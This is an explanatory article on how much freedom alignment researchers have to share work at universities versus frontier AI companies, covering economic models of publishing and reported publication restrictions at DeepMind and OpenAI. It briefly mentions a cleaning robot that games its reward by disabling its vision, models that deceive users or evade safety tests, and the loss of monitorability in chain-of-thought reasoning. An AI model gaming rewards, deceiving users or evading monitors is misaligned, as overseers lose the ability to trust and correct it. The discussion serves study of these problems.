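# Freedom to collaborate on AI alignment research in universities and in companies

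## Who does alignment research and what collaboration involves

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they don't. Universities, frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), nonprofit organisations and government institutes all employ people to do it. Researchers at different employers often trade ideas, reuse one another's code and write papers together. How freely they can do so depends on the employer, and the usual view is that universities allow much more collaboration than companies do.

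The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The definition does not specify whether the intentions are those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate the kind of question that alignment researchers ask. The robot's designers train it with a reward, a numerical score that it learns to maximize, and it earns the reward when it finds no mess. It can do this by cleaning, but also by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Researchers ask how designers can set a goal that does not reward such shortcuts when nobody can list them all in advance.

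In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried one answer, letting people judge behaviour instead of writing the score by hand. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate model learned to predict people's preferences from these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People had to judge less than one percent of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and its rival DeepMind, and the cleaning-robot paper had authors at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

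### Four kinds of employer

University groups rely largely on grants. In the neighbouring field of trust and safety, which studies harm on online platforms, *Bridging Boundaries* (2025) lists grants and government programmes as the sources of academic funding. Alignment research relies more on philanthropy because US federal agencies have shown limited interest in it, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field organises itself. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It expected an academic centre to help establish the field and make it easier for researchers to enter. Universities reward publications, trained students and standing among peers, and they offer intellectual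 autonomy to make up for low pay. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

Frontier AI companies fund alignment research from revenue and investors' money. The Fletcher School at Tufts University reports that Microsoft alone had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024. Companies reward work that improves their models or makes them fit to sell, and alignment can do both, since customers want a model that does what they ask. This may explain why corporate AI research, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concentrates on alignment and testing before release and gives less attention to problems that show up in use, such as bias.

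Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models, depend mainly on donors, few of them large. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians entering the field, names four grantmakers, one of them a government body. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI. Nonprofits value speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Researchers in this part of the field often post results online without waiting for peer review.

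Government institutes spend public money and reward findings that officials can use. The UK AI Security Institute also funds research elsewhere through the Alignment Project. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers, along with charities and other public bodies. OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million in February 2026. That pledge and a further sum from Microsoft took the total past £27 million, and the fund was by then supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI said in the UK government's announcement that it contributed because the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. A university group with such a grant therefore spends company money, though a government institute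 runs the fund.

Counts of alignment researchers are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time technical staff work in AI safety, a field somewhat wider than alignment. Its entries add up to about 130 people in university groups, 90 at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and 50 at the UK institute. The rest, more than half, work at nonprofits and small start-ups. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then estimated each figure by intuition. Readers thought the company numbers were too low, and one inferred from past revisions that the true total might be 1.5 times the estimate, or even double. If the missing people work mostly at companies, the companies' share is well above the 15 percent calculated from these figures.

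### What collaborators share

Open collaboration means joint work in which people at different institutions share ideas, drafts, code and results, and may publish them. Each of these needs its own permission, and an employer can grant one and refuse another.

Researchers share ideas in conversation, and an employer can do little to police this beyond telling staff what to keep quiet about. Drafts are more exposed because someone can forward them. Outside readers also help most at the draft stage, when the authors can still fix the problems they find. OpenAI has opened a blog for material at this stage. Its first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook and invites feedback on ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. The blog gives researchers more freedom to share early work, but a public post differs from a private exchange of drafts because the company chooses what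 appears and colleagues elsewhere see it at the same time as everyone else.

To rerun an experiment, another group needs the code and often the data as well. Anyone repeating the work of Christiano and colleagues would need the program and either the contractors' judgements or the money to collect new ones. Only companies have records of how large numbers of people use their models, and both privacy law and commercial interest discourage sharing them. At universities, research using data about people involves ethics review, which adds paperwork but also makes some projects possible. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) saw the lack of formal ethics review at companies and nonprofits as an obstacle to research with human subjects.

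The most valuable thing to share is usually the model itself. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights, which capture what the model has learned, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Whoever holds the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from an open source model, whose developer also releases components such as source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let others use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. A company that keeps its weights private can still offer model access, which ranges from sending prompts to inspecting the model's internals. OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in steps during 2019, then offered access to its successor, GPT-3, in 2020, according to AI100's *What should the roles of academia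 and industry be* (2021).

Of everything on the list, only releasing weights and publishing a paper are irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. It also says open-weight models have unique benefits for research, but warns that people can tamper with them and use them without oversight.

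Sharing negative results, or experiments that did not work, saves other groups from spending months on the same failure. But these results rarely justify a paper of their own and usually appear as remarks in papers about successes. Christiano and colleagues, for example, reported that their method for choosing which clips to show people made performance worse on some tasks. Researchers who cannot talk freely to outsiders can still publish their successes through official channels, but most of their failures remain unknown outside their organization.

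Credit is settled last and matters most to junior researchers, whose next job depends on having their names on papers. A paper with authors at two institutions also has to satisfy both employers. In late 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models, and her departure from the company followed. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru had written the paper with four other Google scientists and a researcher at the University of Washington. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standards. Google's request also affected the work of a co-author it did not employ.

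Freedom to collaborate therefore comes in degrees, several of which appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report discusses the model's capabilities, limitations and safety properties, but withholds details of its size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. It also says OpenAI will give further technical details to selected outside parties. Nobody outside the company gets the model's weights.

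### How the division arose

The earliest groups were small and on the margins of academia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, dates from 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, and Berkeley's centre followed in 2016. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe".

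Companies offered alignment researchers better conditions than most computer science departments did. In the early 2010s DeepMind gave researchers freedom to work on alignment with more resources and prestige than a university could provide. When OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit, it said it would strongly encourage staff to publish papers, blog posts and code, would share any patents with the world, and would "freely collaborate" with people at many institutions. An early statement of its mission added that OpenAI would not keep information private for private benefit. At Google, Dean ran AI research "like a university", in the words of a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, and his staff produced nearly 500 studies from 2019 on. For a few years, alignment researchers could use a company's computers and have nearly as much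 freedom as a professor. The joint papers of 2016 and 2017 date from this period.

The first signs of change came before any product. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested an initial $1 billion.

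According to Transformer, the real tightening came around 2022, when companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to commercialise their models and restricted what staff could publish and post. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that staff could still do research without a commercial use even as the business grew, but he doubted that staying insulated would be as easy now. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that in February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Dean told Google's researchers to hold back papers until Google had had the chance to build the findings into its products. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would become too powerful to share that way. He added that OpenAI still shared information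 with academic institutions to help develop safeguards.

These changes applied to AI research in general. Google's product rule concerned findings with commercial value, and OpenAI withheld details of how it built GPT-4 but described its safety testing. The changes may have restricted alignment papers less than papers on how to build better models, or restricted them in other ways, for instance when a result reflects badly on a product.

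### The common claim

People in the field usually say that universities give researchers more freedom to collaborate, while companies give them better resources. The claim about resources is well supported. By 2024 industry was producing 90 percent of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Experts interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* likewise stressed companies' usage data and research talent, although several doubted the rigour and neutrality of what companies publish. But a job at a company does not guarantee access to its best models. Some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

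Researchers' freedom to collaborate can depend on what they want to share. A professor can send a draft to anyone but may have no frontier model to share. A company researcher may be able to publish a method in full, with code, but be barred from discussing the model it was meant for. If the professor and that researcher write a paper together, it has to go through the company's publication review, its internal approval process for papers.

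## Why universities reward sharing and companies limit it

Universities and companies both pay for research, but they benefit from it in different ways. An academic's career depends on credit, which comes from publishing a result first. A company makes money from a result by using it while rivals can't, and publishing it may end that advantage.

### Credit for being first

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Merton set out four norms that scientists hold one another to. He inferred them from scientists' habits and writings and from their indignation at colleagues who broke the rules, so the norms describe what scientists approve of, which isn't always what they do. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, not by who makes it. Disinterestedness means submitting work to the scrutiny of peers, whatever one's private motives. Organized skepticism means withholding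 judgment until the evidence is in.

Merton called the norm that matters most for collaboration "communism", though later writers often call it communalism. Under this norm, findings belong to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only a right to recognition. Merton regarded secrecy as the norm's opposite and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, whom later writers admired as a genius but thought selfish for leaving important discoveries unpublished. Merton also saw that the norm conflicted with commercial law. In 1897 a US court held that an invention was the inventor's "absolute property", which the inventor could keep from the public.

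Each scientist could gain by using everyone else's findings while hiding their own, so the norm of sharing needs support. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David looked for that support in how science rewards people. Their 1994 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science*, starts from the point that research is hard for outsiders to monitor. A university can check that a scientist turns up at the laboratory and gives lectures, but not whether the scientist is thinking well, so it has to reward results.

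In *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, David (2003) compared research with mining to explain why results are awkward to pay for. A mine can pay as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but nobody would pay as much for a paper that repeats an earlier one, even though it has some use as a check. Science therefore gives most of the reward to whoever finds a result first. Scientists can only prove they were first by publishing, so those who want credit have a selfish reason to disclose their results. A basic salary, usually tied to teaching, protects them against the risk that a project fails.

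The public also benefits, because other researchers can check a published finding quickly, avoid duplicating it, and apply skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks. But scientists who give their findings away can't live on selling them, so someone else has to pay their salaries. A company has to recover its costs from what it discovers, so it keeps the knowledge secret or holds exclusive rights to it, and either approach slows the spread of that knowledge. David thought that an economy needs both systems and that governments should keep them in balance.

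Dasgupta and David's earlier *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* distinguished science from technology mainly by how urgently people disclose their findings, and less by how abstract the work is or who pays for it. By this test, a university group funded by OpenAI through the UK's Alignment Project is doing science as long as it publishes, and so is a company team that publishes promptly.

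### Who chooses the project

The reward for priority explains why academics publish, but not why universities are needed. The traditional reason is that companies can't fully own their ideas. Others copy them, so companies lose part of the return and invest too little in research. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives a different reason. In its model, companies can buy exclusive rights to an idea at any point, but universities are still needed because their scientists accept lower pay in exchange for choosing their own projects.

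In their model, a line of research produces something worth *V* only if all of its several stages succeed. At each stage, a scientist studies the previous result and then learns which of two strategies they would enjoy more. The practical strategy advances the line with probability *p*, while the alternative never does. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability *α*, but nobody knows this preference at the time of hiring.

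A university lets the scientist choose the research strategy, and it can pay *R*, the wage the scientist would earn in another profession. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability *α*, and that strategy succeeds with probability *p*, so the university's chance of success at each stage is *αp*. A company can order the scientist to follow the practical strategy, which raises the chance to *p*. But a scientist who has to do the less attractive work suffers a loss worth *z*, so the company pays *R* + (1 − *α*)*z* to compensate for that risk in advance.

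Suppose, for illustration, that the final product is worth 100, that the practical strategy succeeds half the time at every stage, and that a free scientist chooses it half the time. The university wage is 2. The loss *z* is 10, so the company wage is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The calculation starts at the last of three stages and works backwards, because the value of an early success depends on what can follow it. At each stage, the better of the two results becomes the value of success at the stage before.

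| Stage | Prize for success | Value in a company | Value in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 0.5 × 100 − 7 = 43 | 0.25 × 100 − 2 = 23 |
| Middle | 43 | 0.5 × 43 − 7 = 14.5 | 0.25 × 43 − 2 = 8.75 |
| First | 14.5 | 0.5 × 14.5 − 7 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 14.5 − 2 ≈ 1.6 |

The company does better when *p* times the prize exceeds *z*, which is 10 here. At the last stage the product is 50. The prize is then so large that wages hardly matter, and it is worth paying to keep the scientist on task. The product is 21.5 at the middle stage and 7.25 at the first, where the prize is too small to justify the wages.

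The best plan is for a university to do the first stage and a company to do the other two. If the company did all three, the project would be worth only 0.25, and if the university did all three, it would lose about 1.1. The company alone would have a one in eight chance of reaching a product, compared with one in sixteen under the best plan, but its expected wage bill would be 12.25 instead of about 4.6, and most of that would be spent on projects that fail. Aghion and colleagues proved that it can't be best for a company to do an early stage and a university a later one, even if the chance of success varies from stage to stage.

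When employers decide how many scientists to hire, moving research into companies too early can also reduce its chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, an eight-stage line of research has a 7.8 percent chance of success if the first three stages take place in universities, and 4.4 percent if a company takes over after the first. The company would hire only about two scientists at the second stage because it has to pay them more. The example exaggerates the effect by setting academic wages at zero, but a milder version occurs whenever academic wages are low enough.

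Aghion and colleagues first assumed that a scientist who pursues the alternative strategy produces nothing, then allowed that this strategy sometimes opens a new line of research. A company ignores such lines if they are too far from a product to be profitable at company wages, which strengthens the case for staying in the university. In the illustration, the middle stage would also belong in the university if the expected value of these new lines exceeded 11.5. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues applied the idea to mouse genetics, where they expected private researchers to concentrate on late-stage projects that end in patents.

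The evidence that companies develop ideas narrowly is thin. Aghion and colleagues cited a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its main line of business between its first business plan and its third year as a public company. They admitted that this was a weak test.

Google and 3M have let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. Aghion and colleagues explained such freedom by supposing that a manager must make an effort to understand a project before overruling the scientist. The effort is more worthwhile when the payoff is large and close, so managers interfere more as a project nears the market. A university administrator doesn't earn more when a professor's work becomes profitable, so has little reason to interfere at any stage. This makes a university's promise of freedom more believable than a company's.

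Google's history roughly fits the model, since the company curbed its researchers' university-like freedom only once chatbots were on the market. But the new rule restricted publication, which the model doesn't explain. Aghion and colleagues assumed that academics publish whatever they don't sell and that companies keep the ideas they buy to themselves. The model also gives academics more freedom than they have in practice. A professor who needs a grant from one of the few funders of alignment research has to consider what those funders want when choosing topics.

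### Bargaining over what to publish

Many companies let their scientists publish, and some promote them for it. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) treats this as the outcome of a bargain. The scientist wants pay and credit from publications and citations, while the company wants profit, which may fall if a paper helps a competitor. They negotiate the wage, how much to publish and whether to take out a patent.

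In a second illustration of the bargain, a project will earn a company 100 after research costs, but a competitor entering the market would take 40 of that. The chance of this is 20 percent if the work stays secret and 60 percent if the scientist publishes it. Publication therefore lowers the company's expected profit, before the scientist's wage, by 16. If the scientist values the credit at 20, publication gives the two of them 4 more to share. With equal bargaining power, the scientist's wage falls from 46 to 28, but the credit brings the total to 48. The company's expected profit after the wage also rises from 46 to 48, because it saves 18 on the wage and loses only 16 to competition. If the credit were worth only 10 to the scientist, they would agree on secrecy.

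A patent makes it harder for competitors to use what a paper reveals, so the company loses less by publishing. But the paper may also help later researchers manage without a licence, which reduces the patent's future income. When the protection against competitors matters more than the lost income, companies that patent their research are more likely to publish it too. This would explain why publishing by companies is most common in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals. Gans and colleagues report that 54 percent of papers by industry authors in biotechnology journals had a matching patent, compared with 30 percent in nanotechnology journals. An AI company whose lead depends on unpatented know-how lacks this protection against competitors.

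Part of the credit for a paper comes later, when other researchers build on it and cite it in their own papers. If scientists expect those researchers to publish nothing, they have less reason to insist on publishing themselves. Gans and colleagues found that the same industry can therefore settle into openness or secrecy, depending on what its members expect of one another. When AI companies began to restrict publication around 2022, each may have made it a little easier for the others to do the same, since a company's researchers would lose less by not publishing when fewer of their peers were publishing.

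### What researchers will give up to publish

Both models assume that scientists will accept lower pay in return for freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) tested this on biologists finishing postdoctoral posts and looking for permanent jobs. Stern asked each candidate about all the job offers they had received and compared the offers made to the same person. Comparing the salaries of different people would have been misleading, because the most capable scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Companies that allowed publication offered about 25 percent less than those that didn't. Offers that let a scientist choose or continue a line of research also came with lower pay.

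The result held when Stern left out academic jobs. It disappeared when Stern did not compare offers made to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability had been hiding the trade-off. The finding therefore depends on candidates with several offers, and the sample was fairly small. Publishing can also make a company more productive, because researchers who take part in open science hear about discoveries earlier. If companies shared that gain with their staff, jobs that allow publishing would pay more. The lower offers suggest that scientists' preference for open science outweighed this effect.

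Aghion and colleagues thought that such a figure might understate how much scientists value freedom, because it leaves out anyone who would refuse a company job at any salary. It could also overstate this, since many scientists may not mind secrecy much. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering how they would trade publishing against pay in company jobs, and found that some were unwilling to give up publishing.

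For *The Price of Silence*, an early report, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in company research jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. This method shows the whole range of preferences, while Stern's job offers show only what the market pays on average. But the jobs in the survey were hypothetical, so nobody had to turn down a real salary. The answers varied widely. Many scientists cared little about publishing, and some regarded it as a burden.

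A company that wants secrecy can therefore hire people who don't mind it, without paying them much extra. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that students who preferred a career in industry cared less about open science and more about salary and access to resources. But among the 1,400 life scientists, abler researchers tended to care more about publishing, so a company that forbids publishing may save on wages but end up with weaker staff.

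Some researchers want to publish to advance the field, and a company that lets them can keep them at a lower wage for a long time. Others want papers that will help them get their next job, and they may use those papers to demand a raise or leave.

None of these studies measured alignment researchers, so the 25 percent gap shouldn't be applied to them. The gap between a PhD stipend and a salary at OpenAI is far too large to be mainly compensation for lost freedom. Some of it reflects the difference between a student and an experienced engineer, and some reflects competition among AI companies for staff. A researcher who turns down an AI company in order to publish freely may give up much more pay than Stern's biologists did. Researchers who mainly want access to frontier models get both a higher salary and more attractive work at a company.

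### Whether the argument holds for alignment

Much alignment research resembles the early stages in Aghion and colleagues' model. Someone studying why a system learns to cheat on its goal may be many steps from anything a company could sell. By their argument, that person belongs in a university. But the model assumes that universities and companies have the same chance of success when a scientist follows the practical strategy, and a university's chance will be lower if an experiment needs a frontier model or a lot of computing power. In the illustration, the first stage would move to the company if the university's chance fell from 0.5 to below about 0.31. Theoretical work and experiments on small models would not be affected.

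A second difference has the opposite effect. In the model, the company collects the whole value of the final product. But a method that makes AI systems safer also protects users of rival products and people who don't use AI, and the company that pays for the research can't charge them. If it could collect only 60 of the 100 in the illustration, it would still take on the last two stages but would lose 4.75 by starting at the first. Aghion and colleagues set aside this traditional argument for public funding, but it applies to alignment with some force.

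Companies have some reason to share alignment results more readily than other research, because the benefits spread so widely. A company loses little if a rival's model becomes less dangerous, and it may gain, since an accident at one company could bring regulation or public distrust on all of them. OpenAI and DeepMind had some of this common interest when they published their joint work on learning from human preferences in 2017. But developers later used that technique to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A method for making a model do what its users ask also makes it a better product, and nobody can be sure when writing a paper whether the safety benefit or the commercial one will matter more.

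Some results may damage a company without helping any competitor's engineers. If researchers find that their employer's model deceives users or evades a safety test, publishing the finding may reduce sales and lead to lawsuits. Gans and colleagues count only the cost of competition, so their analysis omits this damage, which a patent would not reduce. An academic who finds the same flaw earns credit for it. The two employers' incentives therefore differ most over unflattering findings, and these are the findings where a company's publication reviewers have the most reason to intervene.

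Yet companies do publish a great deal, partly out of self-interest. Gans and colleagues note that scientists at the drug company Merck produced more than 10,000 publications between 1985 and 1997, while those at the chipmaker Intel produced 665. The surveys of young scientists suggest that publishing attracts able recruits, and it also gives a company's researchers a standing among academics that helps them learn of new work early. An alignment team has a further reason to publish, because a company's claim that its models are safe is more convincing if outsiders can examine the evidence.

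The two cultures also mix. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared academic and company authors using about 9,000 AI studies that had both a paper and public code. Academics tend to treat code as a way to get a paper published. For company researchers, it also builds a reputation and may bring their employer income. When the two groups worked together, their topics and working habits leaned towards those of industry. Their papers and code were more successful than those of purely academic teams, though successful academics may be more likely to find company partners. The study covered fields such as computer vision and language processing, but a university alignment group that works closely with a company may take on some of its habits along with its resources.

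Universities have their own reasons for secrecy. The most important is that the reward goes to whoever publishes first, which encourages academics to disclose finished results and guard unfinished ones. A student who describes a promising experiment to a larger group risks being scooped, which means that the group completes it sooner. Merton (1968), in *Behavior patterns of scientists*, dismissed the belief that only modern, highly competitive science had produced this fear as a myth. Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus long before then.

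David acknowledges that the race for priority works against the cooperation that scientists profess. Researchers may hold on to raw data that they could still use for another paper. They also put too little work into documenting data, since good documentation rarely earns much credit. Sauermann and Roach add a commercial motive, noting concerns that academics delay publication or withhold some results when they hope to profit from them. Alignment researchers have another reason to be cautious about sharing early ideas, because many can be tested with little equipment and a well-staffed company team could overtake a student within weeks.

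Academics share finished papers more reliably than the drafts, early ideas and failed experiments that collaborators would often find most useful. They are usually free to share these too, but may choose not to unless the group has agreed on authorship. A company researcher may have less to lose from being scooped, since a salary doesn't depend on one paper, but needs the employer's permission to share work outside the company.

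## How AI companies control what their researchers share

An alignment researcher who could email a draft to anyone during a PhD may need approval to send the same email after joining a frontier AI company. The researcher can be fired for sending it without approval. These controls begin with the employment contract, and some continue after the researcher leaves.

### Signing the contract

A typical contract makes everything the researcher learns at work confidential unless the company has already made it public. This includes unpublished results, the size of a model, how engineers trained it, when the company plans to release it and which experiments failed. The researcher needs permission to discuss any of this with outsiders, even in casual conversation at a conference.

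Companies have a legal reason to write the confidentiality clause broadly. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that lets staff discuss training methods with friends at Berkeley may later struggle to convince a court that a departing engineer stole those methods. Even managers who favor openness therefore have a reason to require a formal procedure for each exception.

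Another clause gives the company ownership of what the researcher invents. In California, an employer can't claim an invention that an employee makes entirely in their own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business or planned research. At an AI company, that exception covers almost anything an alignment researcher would want to build with outsiders. If the researcher spends weekends writing code with a former PhD supervisor, the supervisor's university may need the company to give up its claim before anyone can safely release the code.

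Contracts also commonly require researchers to get permission for outside work, paid or unpaid, such as teaching a course, advising a nonprofit or supervising a student. This rule is usually meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but it also gives managers a say in which collaborations begin.

Companies also restrict what their own staff know. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a practice called information tenting. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues the company had admitted to the project. This protects secrets from spies and careless talk, but it can also prevent an alignment researcher studying a model's odd behaviour from learning which change in training caused it and explaining it to others.

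### Getting a draft approved

Researchers' papers go through publication review before release. The companies keep their detailed rules internal, so outsiders know about them mainly from people who have worked under them. One former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, described the process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything that might reflect badly on the company. The former employee said comments from outside the research team were mostly about how the work would look and rarely about whether it was right.

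Company reviewers can approve a draft, ask for changes, delay it or block it. Changes are the hardest for outsiders to notice, because readers of the published paper can't tell that an earlier version made a stronger claim or included another experiment. Delays hurt junior co-authors most, and a PhD student at a partner university has no way to speed up the company's review.

Review also affects which projects researchers start. The same former employee said that researchers who expect a refusal ask themselves why they should put so much time into a project. Suppose two projects would take equally long, and reviewers have a 90 percent chance of approving one and a 50 percent chance of approving the other. A researcher who cares only about published results should choose the riskier project only if publishing it would be worth at least 1.8 times as much. Over several years, this could move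 a team away from sensitive questions even if reviewers never reject a draft. A professor who proposes such a question to the team may be told that nobody has time for it.

### DeepMind's embargo

The most detailed account of publication review at a frontier company is about Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said authors often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing its 2017 work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, if it were new.

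Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that contained ideas competitors could use or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rival models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and such bans were the direct reason some staff left.

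These witnesses were all anonymous, but DeepMind supported part of their account by acknowledging that its policy had changed. The company said it still shared a great deal of research with academics, and it disputed the claim about papers on weaknesses in rival systems. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company routinely publishes such papers after giving the other developer time to fix the flaw. Both accounts could be true if reviewers usually allow these papers but stopped a few that seemed likely to cause a dispute.

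The embargo covers an alignment paper only if DeepMind counts it as "strategic", and DeepMind's definition isn't public. A paper on a new way to train models from human feedback might well qualify, since the method could improve Gemini, while a theoretical paper on how an AI's goals go wrong probably wouldn't. A paper showing that Gemini deceives its users more often than a rival model might contain nothing a competitor could copy, but the three former researchers' account suggests that it would still be hard to publish.

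The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where technical talent goes. DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with roughly twelve before. A quarter of those who left in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers thought that tighter publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research, which fits the evidence that some scientists accept lower pay to publish. But rivals were also offering very large salaries at the time, and the figures can't show how much the rules contributed. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

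### Complaints at OpenAI

Several critics at OpenAI have spoken publicly under their own names. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work as well as people can. He said communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to that article.

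Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, resigned in October 2024, partly because the limits on publishing had "become too much". He had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, he still thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, but had not always agreed with how OpenAI applied its own. He wanted to work at a nonprofit, where he could publish more freely, and OpenAI offered to support that work.

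In December 2025, WIRED cited anonymous sources who said OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing economic research on harms such as job losses and preferred to promote positive findings, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Tom Cunningham, an economist on the economic research team, had left that September. In a parting message, he wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. According to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, WIRED learned of the message from people who knew about it, and Cunningham declined to comment.

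OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the research covered disruption as well as benefits. WIRED also obtained a memo to staff from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world, it should take responsibility for outcomes and build solutions as well as raise problems. This is a reasonable position for a company, but it sets a standard that university economists don't face, since they can publish evidence that AI destroys jobs without offering a remedy.

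The team's place in the organisation may have mattered too. Until October 2024 it belonged to the group that Brundage advised, which studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. It then moved under Chatterji, who, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, reports to Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Someone in that role has to worry about how politicians will react to a finding. Alignment researchers who report to a head of research or safety may face less of this pressure, so the episode is only indirect evidence about them.

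A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar when making claims about how good AI will be than when discussing its downsides.

### Which alignment papers companies have reason to stop

The case for review is strongest for papers on capabilities (work that makes models more powerful), because competitors can copy the methods. Alignment papers usually give them less to copy. Safety can also be a reason to keep capabilities research secret. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish such research because it does not want to speed up AI progress.

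Some alignment papers contain information that a company has good reason to protect. A study of real conversations with a chatbot may expose what users thought was private. A full description of how a company monitors its models can help an attacker avoid the monitor. A method for removing a model's safeguards may be a hazardous finding, a result that could help someone cause harm if published in full. Researchers can often remove the names, code or instructions and still publish the main result.

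Alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research when a safety problem comes from the way a company built its model. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, investigated why the company's Astra models had become harder to monitor in this way. A useful paper on the cause might have to reveal details of how OpenAI built the models. University researchers would need those details to look for a remedy, but a competitor could use them too.

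If reviewers block an unflattering result but would have approved a flattering one with the same amount of technical detail, the company is protecting its reputation. Secrecy or safety may explain the decision if they would have blocked both. The reported reluctance to publish poor results about Gemini looks like an attempt to protect the company's reputation, as does the uneven standard that the former OpenAI researcher described. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, though, because they would need to see both drafts.

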